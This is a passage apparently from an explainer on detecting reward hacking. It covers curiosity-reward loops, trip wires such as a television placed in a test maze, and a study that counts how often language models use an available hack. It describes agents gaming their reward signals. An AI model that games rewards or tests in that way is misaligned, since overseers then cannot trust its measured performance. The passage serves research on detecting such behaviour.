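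This pattern is less reliable for curiosity, because a curiosity reward normally falls as the model learns. In a loop, the reward may stop falling while coverage stops growing. If the reward has vanished, it will be close to zero although much of the environment remains unseen. A flat reward can look like a loop on a graph, because the reward stays well above zero in both cases. A designer could tell them apart by using the same frozen model to score the trained agent and one that acts at random. The trained agent should score higher if it is in a loop, and about the same if the reward is flat.

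Amodei and colleagues also suggest trip wires, weaknesses that designers plant and monitor. A television in a test maze can serve as one, because an agent that keeps using the remote control shows that its reward doesn't work properly when there is randomness. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* similarly measures hacking in language models by running a model on test examples where a hack is possible and counting how many responses use it.

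Both methods test only for weaknesses that researchers already have in mind. A television would not have exposed the delayed sound in Alien, which Dean's team found when they examined the games where their agent did badly.
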